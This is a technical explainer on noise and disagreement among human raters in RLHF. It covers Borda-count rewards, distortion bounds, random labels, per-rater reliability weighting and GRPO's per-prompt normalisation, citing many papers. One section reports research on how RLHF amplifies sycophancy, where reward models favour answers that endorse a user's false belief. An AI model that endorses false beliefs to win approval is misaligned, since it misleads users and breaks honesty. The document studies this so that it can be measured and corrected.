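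Inconsistent raters can also push results in one direction instead of cancelling one another out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would flip some close verdicts too, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. More votes from the same kind of raters would not average out that bias.

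Asking raters to explain their votes may not reveal why they voted as they did. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between AI answers and then justified their choices, but in 200 cases the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some defended the rejected answer by citing its contents. This shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a stable preference, though it doesn't show that the original choices were random.

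Wu also flipped labels in reward-model training data. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is worrying because the repeat votes suggest that slips cluster on close pairs.

Much disagreement between raters has identifiable causes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 pairs on which raters disagreed from each of two data sets, and found that they differed over formatting, taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds ambiguous text and unclear instructions to these causes. A developer can fix unclear instructions, but raters with different tastes would still disagree even if the instructions were perfect and they followed them with perfect care.

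### What a pooled reward measures

When raters want different things, their pooled votes may not fit any reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two-thirds of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. Three equal groups with consistent rankings can produce this cycle. Matching each majority requires a reward gap of ln 2, so the three gaps would have to add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle always add up to zero. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same reward, and the policy stays at the reference model for any λ.

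In general, the reward ranks answers by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. At the best fit, changing one answer's score slightly must leave the loss unchanged, so the average of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) over the answers z that y meets equals y's actual average win rate. This predicted average rises with r(y), so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the result for raters with hidden differences, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

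The Borda count depends directly on how many people prefer an answer, but only indirectly on how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. In their example, 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant, while 20% are poor and gain 50 points. Mentioning it raises average utility by 9.2 points. Yet if everyone votes for their own interest, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80 to 20, and its reward is 1.39 lower than that of the answer that leaves it out.

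If raters' slips are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, which are fairly mild conditions, the reward still ranks answers by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are lasting differences between people, no deterministic method can always recover this ranking from their comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They also propose detecting the problem with a reward model that predicts a spread of utilities for each answer as well as an average. They tried this on Anthropic's comparisons, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The average scores accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The method thus detected the mixture of aims without using labels for them. Erratic raters can also produce a wide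 spread, though, so a developer can use it to decide where to look but not to identify the cause.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out the worst case. Each user has their own utilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and votes by the Bradley-Terry rule with rationality coefficient b. (They call this coefficient a temperature, although a higher value means less noise.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns. They take the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of what was possible. The bounds use the quantity

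D(b) = (b/2) × (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

- If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(b) when the number of possible answers is large.
- Nash learning from human feedback guarantees D(b), whatever the reference model and the limit on KL divergence. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a head-to-head vote.
- RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at most D(b)². For large b, its worst case is at least about b, twice the optimum.
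- With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in b. If the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently, it can be unbounded even at a fixed b.

| b | Noise scale s | D(b) | D(b)², the limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A noise scale of 2 on a ten-point scale, as in the running example, corresponds to b = 5. Surprisingly, the guarantees get worse as individual raters become more reliable. A reliable rater nearly always votes for their favourite, whether they care a little or a lot, so the pooled vote share carries little information about how strongly raters prefer an answer. When raters are very noisy, each rater's chance of picking an answer rises almost in proportion to the utility gap, so the pooled vote share reflects the average gap.

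The proof of the lower limit uses populations like this one, with b = 5. A small group, 2.5% of users, gets a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer. The remaining 97.5% get 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group votes for A almost every time, the large group votes against it just over half the time, and the vote on every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. A's average utility is 2.5 times that of any other answer, but the votes don't distinguish it from the rest.

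This weakens the case for matching, in which developers lower κ as raters become more reliable. If the raters disagree, developers would be following the votes more closely just when the votes carry less information about how much people care. The bound doesn't give a better value for the coefficient, because it compares each policy with the best one at the same KL divergence and so applies at any setting. This isn't a reason to seek out noisy raters either, because the limits assume unlimited votes, and at low b it takes a great many votes to learn anything.

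*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong views. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of voter in the population, because the second vote shows which preferences the same rater holds.

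Personalization can also raise average utility above what any single policy achieves. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy whose answers depend on the user's groups, and show that it achieves the D(b) limit for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

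### Why no coefficient removes a shared bias

A bias that raters share affects the reward in the same way as a real difference in quality. If answer 2 is better but raters prefer answer 1 by 7 to 3, answer 1 has the higher reward by 0.85. A policy that started from even odds then gives the better answer 30% of the time at λ = 1, 0.02% at λ = 0.1, and 48% at λ = 10. Lowering λ amplifies the bias, while raising it weakens the bias along with everything useful in the votes. Only a negative λ would raise the better answer above its starting share of 50%, and it would also reverse every pair that raters had judged correctly.

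Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this to any number of answers. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y does this and 0 if it corrects the user. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/λ)/Z, so its average of g is the reference model's average of g × e^(r/λ), divided by Z. Since Z is the reference model's average of e^(r/λ), subtracting the original average of g leaves

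change in sycophancy = Cov(g, e^(r/λ))/Z,

where the covariance is over the reference model's answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when sycophantic answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/λ). If the reference model is sycophantic with probability p, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/λ) over sycophantic and correcting answers, the change is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a reference model that rarely endorses false beliefs offers some protection, but a small coefficient can overwhelm it. If the reference model endorses a false belief 1% of the time and raters favour the endorsement by 7 to 3, the rate rises to 2.3% at λ = 1 and to 98% at λ = 0.1.

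When λ is large, the change is roughly Cov(g, r)/λ, so raising λ further shrinks it without changing its direction. When λ is small, the direction can reverse because a few answers with very high rewards dominate the averages. Lowering λ can then reduce sycophancy if those answers are corrections, or increase it if they are sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score sycophantic answers higher than corrections. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the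 others.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward rather than the coefficient. Their method subtracts λ ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of sycophantic answers whenever that term is positive, which returns sycophancy to the reference model's rate. In the two-answer example, the penalty is 0.85 at every λ, equal to the bias. But the method needs a reliable detector of sycophantic answers, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They derive the correction but do not test it.

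### Discounting votes that look biased

Horter and colleagues intervene earlier, while the reward model is learning from the votes. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each vote then gets its own rationality coefficient,

b = sigmoid(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the threshold at which b falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. The reward model minimises −log sigmoid(b(r_chosen − r_rejected)), so a vote with b near zero has little influence.

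On the larger of their two data sets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A vote with D = 0.3 gets b = 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets b = 0.05. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With b = 1 for everyone, the best fit favours the biased answer by ln 3, or 1.1. If the biased votes have b = 0.05 and the correct vote has b = 0.95, the best fit favours the correct answer by about 2.6. If every vote had the same lower b, the best fit would favour the biased answer by more than 1.1.

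They tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer by three to one. The KL coefficient stayed at 0.04 throughout. The table shows how often Mistral-7B gave the correct answer:

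| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with b = 1 for every vote | about 1.8% | about 10% |
| Trained with b adjusted for each vote | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Fixing b at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better than fixing it at 1, and neither did random values. On CogBias, the adjusted method also helped when the simulated votes were evenly split (82.7% correct, against 47.9% with b = 1) and when they were five to one in favour of the biased answer (53.5% against 1.8%). The collapse to 1.8% is to be expected with a small KL coefficient and a shared bias. If 0.04 were exactly λ, it would raise the raters' three-to-one odds to the 25th power.

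The improvement over the untrained model on BRU was not statistically significant because the test set had only 21 questions. More importantly, the method depends on a judge that can already recognise the bias. The judge picked out the more biased answer 98% of the time on BRU and 82% on CogBias. On CogBias, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was systematically wrong. The trained model gained more than 80 percentage points over training with b = 1 where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but at most one point where it was below 55%.

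The votes were also simulated, and every question had an answer that the researchers treated as correct. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism. If people split because their tastes differed, the same method would discount whichever side the judge considered biased.

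## When reliability differs between raters

Horter and colleagues lowered the rationality coefficient of individual votes that looked biased. Raters also differ in how reliably they judge, because some are more careful or know more. Suppose all raters have the same utilities u, but each has their own rationality coefficient b. The usual practice of pooling their votes and fitting one reward model treats them all as equally reliable.

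### Pooling compresses large gaps

Let half of the raters be careful, with b = 2, and half careless, with b = 0.5. When answer 1 is better by 1 point of utility, careful raters pick it with probability sigmoid(2), or 88%, and careless raters with probability sigmoid(0.5), or 62%. The average is 75%, which is a log-odds gap of 1.11. Other gaps in utility give:

| Utility gap | Careful raters pick answer 1 | Careless raters pick answer 1 | Pooled log-odds | Log-odds per point |
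|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 88% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The last column is the pool's effective rationality coefficient. Near a tie it is 1.25, the average of 2 and 0.5. It falls towards 0.5 as the gap grows, because careful raters stop making mistakes and nearly all the wrong votes come from careless ones.

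In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds per point would be the same for every gap, because log-odds have to add up. Suppose three answers are spaced 1 point apart. The pooled log-odds are 1.11 for each pair of neighbours and 1.79 for the outer pair, but Bradley-Terry requires 2.21 for the outer pair. When raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts neighbours 0.99 apart in log-odds. It predicts that the better answer gets 73% of votes between neighbours and 88% in the outer pair, while the actual shares are 75% and 86%. Errors this small are easy to miss in a calibration check.

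No single KL coefficient undoes this compression. A developer who wants the policy's log-odds to move by 1 for each point of utility (κ = 1) needs λ = 1.11 for a 1-point utility gap and λ = 0.69 for a 4-point gap. If the developer uses λ = 1.11 for both, the 4-point gap multiplies the policy's odds by 12 instead of 55. A developer who only wants to reproduce the pool's split can still use λ = 1, but the policy then copies the careless raters' mistakes.

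### Random labels put a ceiling on the reward

Some votes have nothing to do with the answers, for instance when a rater clicks at random to finish sooner. If a share ε of votes is random and g is the log-odds gap among attentive votes, then

P(vote for answer 1) = (1 − ε) sigmoid(g) + ε/2.

If a fraction ε of the labels are random, answer 2 gets at least ε/2 of the votes, however bad it is. With 10% random labels, answer 1 gets at most 95% of the votes, which is odds of 19 to 1, so the reward gap can't exceed ln 19, or 2.94. With 20% random labels, the odds are at most 9 to 1 and the gap can't exceed ln 9, or 2.20.

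| Attentive votes split | True gap | Gap with 10% random | Gap with 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 95 to 5 | 2.94 | 2.25 | 1.82 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 2.77 | 2.11 |
| 100 to 0 | No limit | 2.94 | 2.20 |

Suppose the reference model gives a safe answer and a dangerous one equally often, and every attentive rater rejects the dangerous one. If 10% of labels are random, a policy at λ = 1 still gives the dangerous answer 5% of the time. Lowering λ reduces this, but no single value makes the policy match attentive raters on every pair. Matching them takes λ = 0.60 on a pair they split 99 to 1 and λ = 0.89 on a pair they split 70 to 30.

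The 10% figure comes from Christiano and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of RLHF on video games and simulated robots. They included the share of random votes in the formula for the votes because people sometimes err even when the difference is obvious. Stray votes then count as random clicking and no longer put a ceiling on the reward. The standard loss for reward models has no term for random votes.

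*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mixture to describe an annotator who answers some questions with full attention and the rest at random. Pooled votes look the same whether a tenth of the raters always click at random or all of them do so a tenth of the time. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to record who cast each vote.

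### A separate coefficient for each rater

With rater identities, the developer can give rater k a separate coefficient:

P(rater k prefers answer 1) = sigmoid(b_k(u₁ − u₂)).

The developer then fits the utilities and all the coefficients together. How much each vote contributes follows from the likelihood:

1. Write g for the utility gap u₁ − u₂ and p for sigmoid(bg), the chance that the rater picks answer 1.
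2. The logarithm of the likelihood changes with g at a rate of b(1 − p) after a vote for answer 1 and −bp after a vote for answer 2.
3. Differentiating again gives −b²p(1 − p) in both cases. Its size, b²p(1 − p), is the Fisher information in one vote, and the variance of the estimated gap is about 1 divided by the total information.
4. Near a tie, p is 1/2, so a vote carries information of b²/4.

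Near a tie, a vote from a careful rater therefore carries 1 unit of information and a vote from a careless rater carries 1/16. It takes sixteen careless votes to match the precision of one careful vote, because most of the careless votes cancel one another. In deciding which answer is better, though, votes count in proportion to b, so four careless votes for one answer cancel one careful vote for the other.

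Near a tie, keeping track of which rater cast each vote increases the information from a set of votes by a factor of the average of b² divided by the square of the average b. For the half-and-half pool, this is 2.125/1.5625 = 1.36, equivalent to having 36% more votes. If the KL coefficient follows reward-model error, the part of the coefficient that comes from rater noise shrinks by about a quarter. If a tenth of the raters click at random and the rest are equally reliable, the information gain is only 11%.

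The rule that information grows with b² holds only for close calls:

| Utility gap | Information, b = 2 | Information, b = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.059 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.026 | 0.05 |

When one answer is better than the other by 4 points, a careless rater's vote gives twenty times as much information about the size of the gap as a careful rater's. Careful raters nearly always pick the better answer whether the gap is 4 points or 8, but how often careless raters make mistakes still depends on the gap.

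In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) turned this into a method for choosing which rater to ask. They simulated 21 raters, with b spaced evenly from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. For each of 100 questions, the algorithm asked the rater whose answer it expected to reduce its error most. Over 100 repetitions, this worked better than always asking the most reliable rater or choosing one at random. The algorithm began with reliable raters, whose answers show which restaurant is better, and moved on to less reliable ones, whose mistakes show how much better it is. The size of the reward gap also matters in RLHF, because the optimal policy depends on e^(r/λ). But the simulated algorithm knew every rater's b, and the raters' mistakes followed the Boltzmann rule exactly. With real raters,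 a few random clicks would make the gap seem smaller.

In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's *The Expertise Problem* (2022), agents achieved higher rewards when they asked the most reliable rater. Four simulated teachers were each reliable in a different part of a task, and an agent learned either from a randomly chosen teacher or from the one with the highest b for the question. On a walking task, the final reward averaged 259 with random teachers and 890 with the best ones. On a pole-balancing task, it rose from 396 to 756, but that gain is uncertain because there were only five runs and the standard deviations were above 330. Teachers far outside their expertise had b close to zero, so their votes carried no information at any gap. The algorithm again had the true values of b, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be available with real people.

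### Learning who is reliable

Developers can estimate relative reliability from raters who judge the same pairs. Without that overlap, a rater who looks steadier may just have seen easier pairs. If one rater's votes have log-odds of 2 and 4 on two pairs and another's have log-odds of 0.5 and 1, the first rater's b is four times the second's. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) estimates utilities and rationality coefficients together in this way. It shows that if raters share utilities, their choices determine the ratios between their coefficients. It also reports that the method beats assuming equal rationality in tests where agents acted on the learned utilities.

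The votes still don't determine the common scale, so developers have to fix it by convention, for example by setting one rater's b to 1. At λ = 1, the policy then matches that rater. For a 1-point gap and even starting odds, it gives the better answer 88% of the time if the rater is careful and 62% if the rater is careless. Separate coefficients remove the compression of large gaps, but the developer still has to decide which rater's noise to match. The menu argument doesn't settle this, because raters drawn at random from the pool would produce a half-and-half mixture of those two policies, which no single λ gives in general.

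An older approach, Crowd-BT (2013), describes each rater by a probability η of reporting the true preference instead of its opposite. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that it amounts to a Bradley-Terry model with one such weight per annotator. A rater with η = 0.95 behaves like one who clicks at random 10% of the time. A rater with low η makes mistakes even on obvious comparisons, whereas a rater with low b makes most mistakes on close calls. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses b and derives an algorithm for learning it jointly with the rewards. The algorithm is meant to handle crowdworkers who lack knowledge or answer carelessly to earn more.

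All these estimates are unstable for raters with few votes. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion understanding, deals with this by starting every annotator's reliability from a Beta(10, 2) prior, whose mean is 0.83. If an annotator answered their first three questions with known answers incorrectly, the estimate would fall to 0.67 instead of zero.

Questions with known answers, called golden questions, can also test raters directly. Liu, Cai and colleagues choose the pairs on which a reward model is most confident and mix them into the ordinary work. On most of the six data sets they checked, the reward model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. In an experiment with 90 annotators from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, they compared these questions with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got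 every golden question right were more accurate on the other questions than those who didn't, and this gap was larger than the one between annotators who passed and failed the attention checks.

Golden questions are better at catching random clicking than at measuring b. On a 4-point gap, a rater with b = 1 errs 2% of the time and one with b = 2 almost never does, so fifty such questions barely separate them. Yet near a tie, the second rater's votes are worth four times as much. Paying a bonus for good results doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when annotators adjust their effort to the test, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, rather than exponentially as it would with fixed effort.

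### Tests on language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested per-rater reliability on real preference data. For each annotator, their method estimates how often they vote for answer 1, answer 2 or a tie, given the true preference. It alternates between inferring the true preferences from the votes and re-estimating the annotators. It then drops the pairs it considers ties and gives pairs on which reliable annotators agree more weight in training. One data set, MultiPref, had 10,461 comparisons by 227 identified annotators. With DPO, the win rates against two versions of GPT-4 were:

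| | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.55% | 43.7% | 50.82% | 78.2% |
| DPO with reliability | 38.30% | 46.6% | 51.95% | 77.1% |

Across two data sets, two models and three training methods, 32 of 36 scores improved and four fell slightly. The largest gains mostly came with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. On HelpSteer2, one of the two data sets, SimPO had lowered Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and the reliability method raised it to 26.1%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the record as a substitute. Gains on HelpSteer2 are therefore weak evidence that the method works by finding reliable people.

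Dropping doubtful pairs probably accounts for part of the improvement. The method classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator counted equally. Removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence raised DPO's Arena-Hard score for Llama from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the full gain.

The method also doesn't restore the log-odds scale that matching needs. It reduces each pair's votes to one winner, which removes the dissenting votes that would keep the reward gap finite. Giving a pair less weight makes its gap grow more slowly but doesn't set a lower target.

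Luo and colleagues estimate the reliability of each comparison without using rater identities. Their weight w plays the same role as η in Crowd-BT. It stays at 1 when the policy agrees with a label or mildly disagrees, falls when the policy contradicts the label more strongly, and can reach 0, which reverses the label. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons, flipped some labels at random, and measured the win rate against DPO trained on the original labels, with a reward model as judge:

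| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO corrected for the known flip rate | Weighted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The method did well even though it marked only about 30% of the flipped labels as suspect, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones. A rival method, PLC-DPO, spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs and did about as well, averaging 54.0% against 54.1% when labels were flipped. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. The benefit may therefore come mainly from fitting surprising labels less strongly, rather than from identifying the wrong ones.

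Some errors in identifying flipped labels are unavoidable. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the true gap g and thinks a flip as likely as not will misjudge whether a label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|g|), which is 30% for a 70 to 30 pair. Tracking raters helps because a rater's other votes also provide evidence about whether the label was flipped.

### When minority values look like noise

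All these methods assume that raters share the same utilities. A rater with different values will often vote against the majority, and the model will estimate a lower reliability for that rater as a result.

Suppose that all raters are careful, with b = 2, and every gap is 1 point. On half of the pairs, all raters prefer the same answer. On the other half, 20% of raters prefer the opposite answer from the rest. Overall, this minority votes for the majority's preferred answer half the time, so a model with one shared utility would set their b to about zero, as if they clicked at random. On the disputed pairs, pooling all the votes gives a log-odds gap of 0.99, but the gap rises to 2 once the model gives the minority's votes no weight. If the policy starts with equal probability on both answers and λ = 1, it ends with 88% on the majority's answer instead of 73%. If the minority disagreed on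 most pairs, Crowd-BT would give them an η below one half and count each of their votes as evidence for the answer they rejected.

Huang and colleagues list cultural background, capability and attention as reasons annotators differ in reliability. They say their "true preference" is a statistical summary and not necessarily the one correct answer, but their method still scores annotators by how well they agree with it. They attribute the lowest scores on MultiPref to annotators with few votes, which leaves open how much differences in values affect the other scores.

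A developer can protect minorities by using golden questions to measure reliability only on pairs where values don't differ. In the example, the minority would pass any test drawn from the undisputed half. However, a reward model trained on pooled votes can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds obvious from one where 5% of raters disagree on principle. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the questions the model selects, and those experts could look for disputes over values.

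Another option is to model the differences in values directly. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) gives each group of raters its own noise scale and lets the reward depend on the group. The model can then explain a minority's votes by different preferences instead of more noise. But if each group has a fully separate reward, doubling both a group's rewards and its noise scale doesn't change its predicted votes, so the fitted scale no longer measures reliability. Finding the groups is also hard. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying types of annotators takes rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise comparisons. Halpern and colleagues have a more hopeful result for two comparisons per rater.

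*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) avoids scoring reliability. It fits a separate reward model for each rater, with b fixed at 1, and builds each model from a few components that all raters share. A jury of these models then votes by ranking candidate answers. Because each juror contributes only a ranking, the scale of its rewards doesn't affect the vote, and a minority rater's vote counts as much as anyone else's, but so does a careless rater's.

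## When reliability differs between subjects and prompts

A single rater is more consistent on some subjects than on others. A rater can run two programs to see which one works, but might choose differently between the same two essays on another day. Raters always compare answers to the same prompt, so the noise in their choices on that prompt sets the scale of its rewards. The formula r = u/s still holds, but s differs between subjects.

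Suppose raters have b = 3 on code and b = 0.5 on essays, and in each case one answer is better by 1 point of utility. The difference in reward, measured in log-odds, is 3 for the code and 0.5 for the essay. At λ = 0.5, training multiplies the policy's odds of giving the better answer by e^(3/0.5) = 403 for the code and by e^(0.5/0.5) = 2.7 for the essay. If the policy was equally likely to give either answer before training, it now gives the better program 99.8% of the time and the better essay 73% of the time, although the difference in utility is the same.

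Other ways of setting the coefficient multiply the odds by very different factors:

| Coefficient | Code (b = 3) | Essay (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 403 | 2.7 |
| λ = 1 (matching) | 20 | 1.6 |
| κ = 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| κ = 0.5, raised for reward-model error with ten votes per pair | 5.9 | 2.9 |

Under matching, the policy should move further on code than on essays, but not this far. Raters prefer the better program at odds of 20 to 1, and 403 is about the square of those odds.

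If the reward already accounts for rater noise, there is no reason to change λ between subjects, because the essay's reward gap is six times smaller. On this view, the figure of 403 is not in itself a problem. But a developer who counts each unit of KL as a fixed loss of quality should keep κ constant. Since λ = κb, a κ of 0.5 gives λ = 1.5 for code and 0.25 for essays. Equal differences in quality then change the policy equally.

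If the coefficient follows reward-model error, it also depends on how many votes each subject has. With ten votes on each of these pairs, κ should rise by about 12% for the code and 85% for the essay. With a thousand votes, both factors return to about 7.4. A subject with few comparisons needs a larger κ than one with many, even if raters are equally reliable on both.

The last two rows of the table assume a quality scale that covers both code and essays. The votes don't establish such a scale, because raters never compare a program with an essay. Lopsided votes on code could mean that raters judge code reliably, or that programs differ more in quality than essays do because some programs crash. Matching avoids this problem because it uses only the odds.

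### How much agreement varies

Agreement differs between tasks. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired raters more often on one task than on another. The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreement rates is harder to interpret because both the raters and the tasks differed.

Self-agreement also depends on how hard the comparison is. For the ChatGPT users who repeated their comparisons, it corresponds to a log-odds gap of about 1.7 when they had called one answer "much better" and 0.9 when they had called it "slightly better". The raters are the same people, so the gap is probably smaller because the answers were closer in quality. A developer who interpreted the smaller gap as a lower b would mistake the difficulty of the comparisons for carelessness by the raters.

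*Labels have Human Values* gives an indirect measure of how reliability varies in Anthropic's comparisons, which it sorts into seven groups by the values at stake, such as information seeking, or justice and rights. A reward model that did not use the groups predicted 61% of votes correctly, with a standard deviation of 2 points between groups. Its calibration varied more. The slope of actual against predicted vote shares averaged 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Near a tie, a coefficient of 1 on these scores would therefore act like λ = 0.98 in a group one standard deviation below the average and like λ = 1.28 in a group one standard deviation above it. This difference is small compared with the sixfold one in the example, but it reflects only the variation that the reward model did not learn, and the comparisons are grouped by values rather than subjects.

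### Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, removes differences in scale between prompts. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out what this does to the objective. With γ for the coefficient on the normalised reward, the effect on λ follows in four steps:

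1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the log-odds reward across the policy's answers to a prompt. In a large group, the objective is the average of r/σ minus γ times the penalty, apart from a constant.
2. Multiplying by σ gives the average of r minus γσ times the penalty, so the prompt's effective coefficient is λ = γσ.
3. Since r = u/s, σ equals the standard deviation of utility divided by s.
4. Hence κ = λs = γ × the standard deviation of utility. The noise scale has cancelled.

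Whitening the rewards across a whole data set also cancels a change in noise that affects every prompt, but it leaves the reward gap for code six times as large as the gap for essays. GRPO removes that difference too. If the policy gives both answers to a prompt equally often, the standard deviation of the rewards is 1.5 for code and 0.25 for essays, so the normalised gap is 2 for both. At γ = 0.5, the effective λ is 0.75 for code and 0.125 for essays.

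The standard deviation changes as the policy does, so these are only starting values. Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's usual penalty acts like a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. At a stationary point, the normalised reward plus γπ₀/π must be the same for every answer. With two answers, an even reference model and a share p for the better one, this requires

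1/√(p(1 − p)) = (γ/2) × (1/(1 − p) − 1/p), so p = (1 + 1/√(1 + γ²))/2.

The reward gap doesn't appear in the solution, so at γ = 0.5 the policy gives the better answer 95% of the time for both the code and the essay. At γ = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used training library, it does so 99.96% of the time.

In groups of two, the normalised rewards are always +1 and −1, whether the original rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10. Rater noise affects the normalised rewards only if the reward itself is noisy. If a fresh human vote decided each pair, the better answer's average advantage would be 0.91 for code and 0.24 for essays. At γ = 0.5, the policy would then give the better answer 80% of the time for code and 62% for essays.

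Under matching, GRPO's division is a mistake because it discards the raters' odds. A developer who wants a constant κ may welcome it if answers vary in quality by the same amount on every prompt. It should most worry someone concerned about reward-model error. If eight answers are equally good and their scores differ by 0.05 only because of such error, the division makes that error as large as a real difference between a working program and a broken one.

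Developers can restore the scale by omitting the division. Vojnovic and Yun show that doing this and using the ordinary KL divergence recovers the standard RLHF objective. A smaller change is to divide by a statistic computed over many prompts. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the past mean and standard deviation of a whole preference group. It argues that ordinary GRPO gives too much influence to groups with moderate pass rates, because the average size of the normalised reward is proportional to √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of answers that pass. The signal is therefore 1.7 times as strong at ρ = 0.5 as at 0.9. Without the division the ratio would be 2.8, so the division reduces that imbalance. If the groups were subjects, the method would preserve differences in scale between coding prompts but still erase the difference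 between code and essays.

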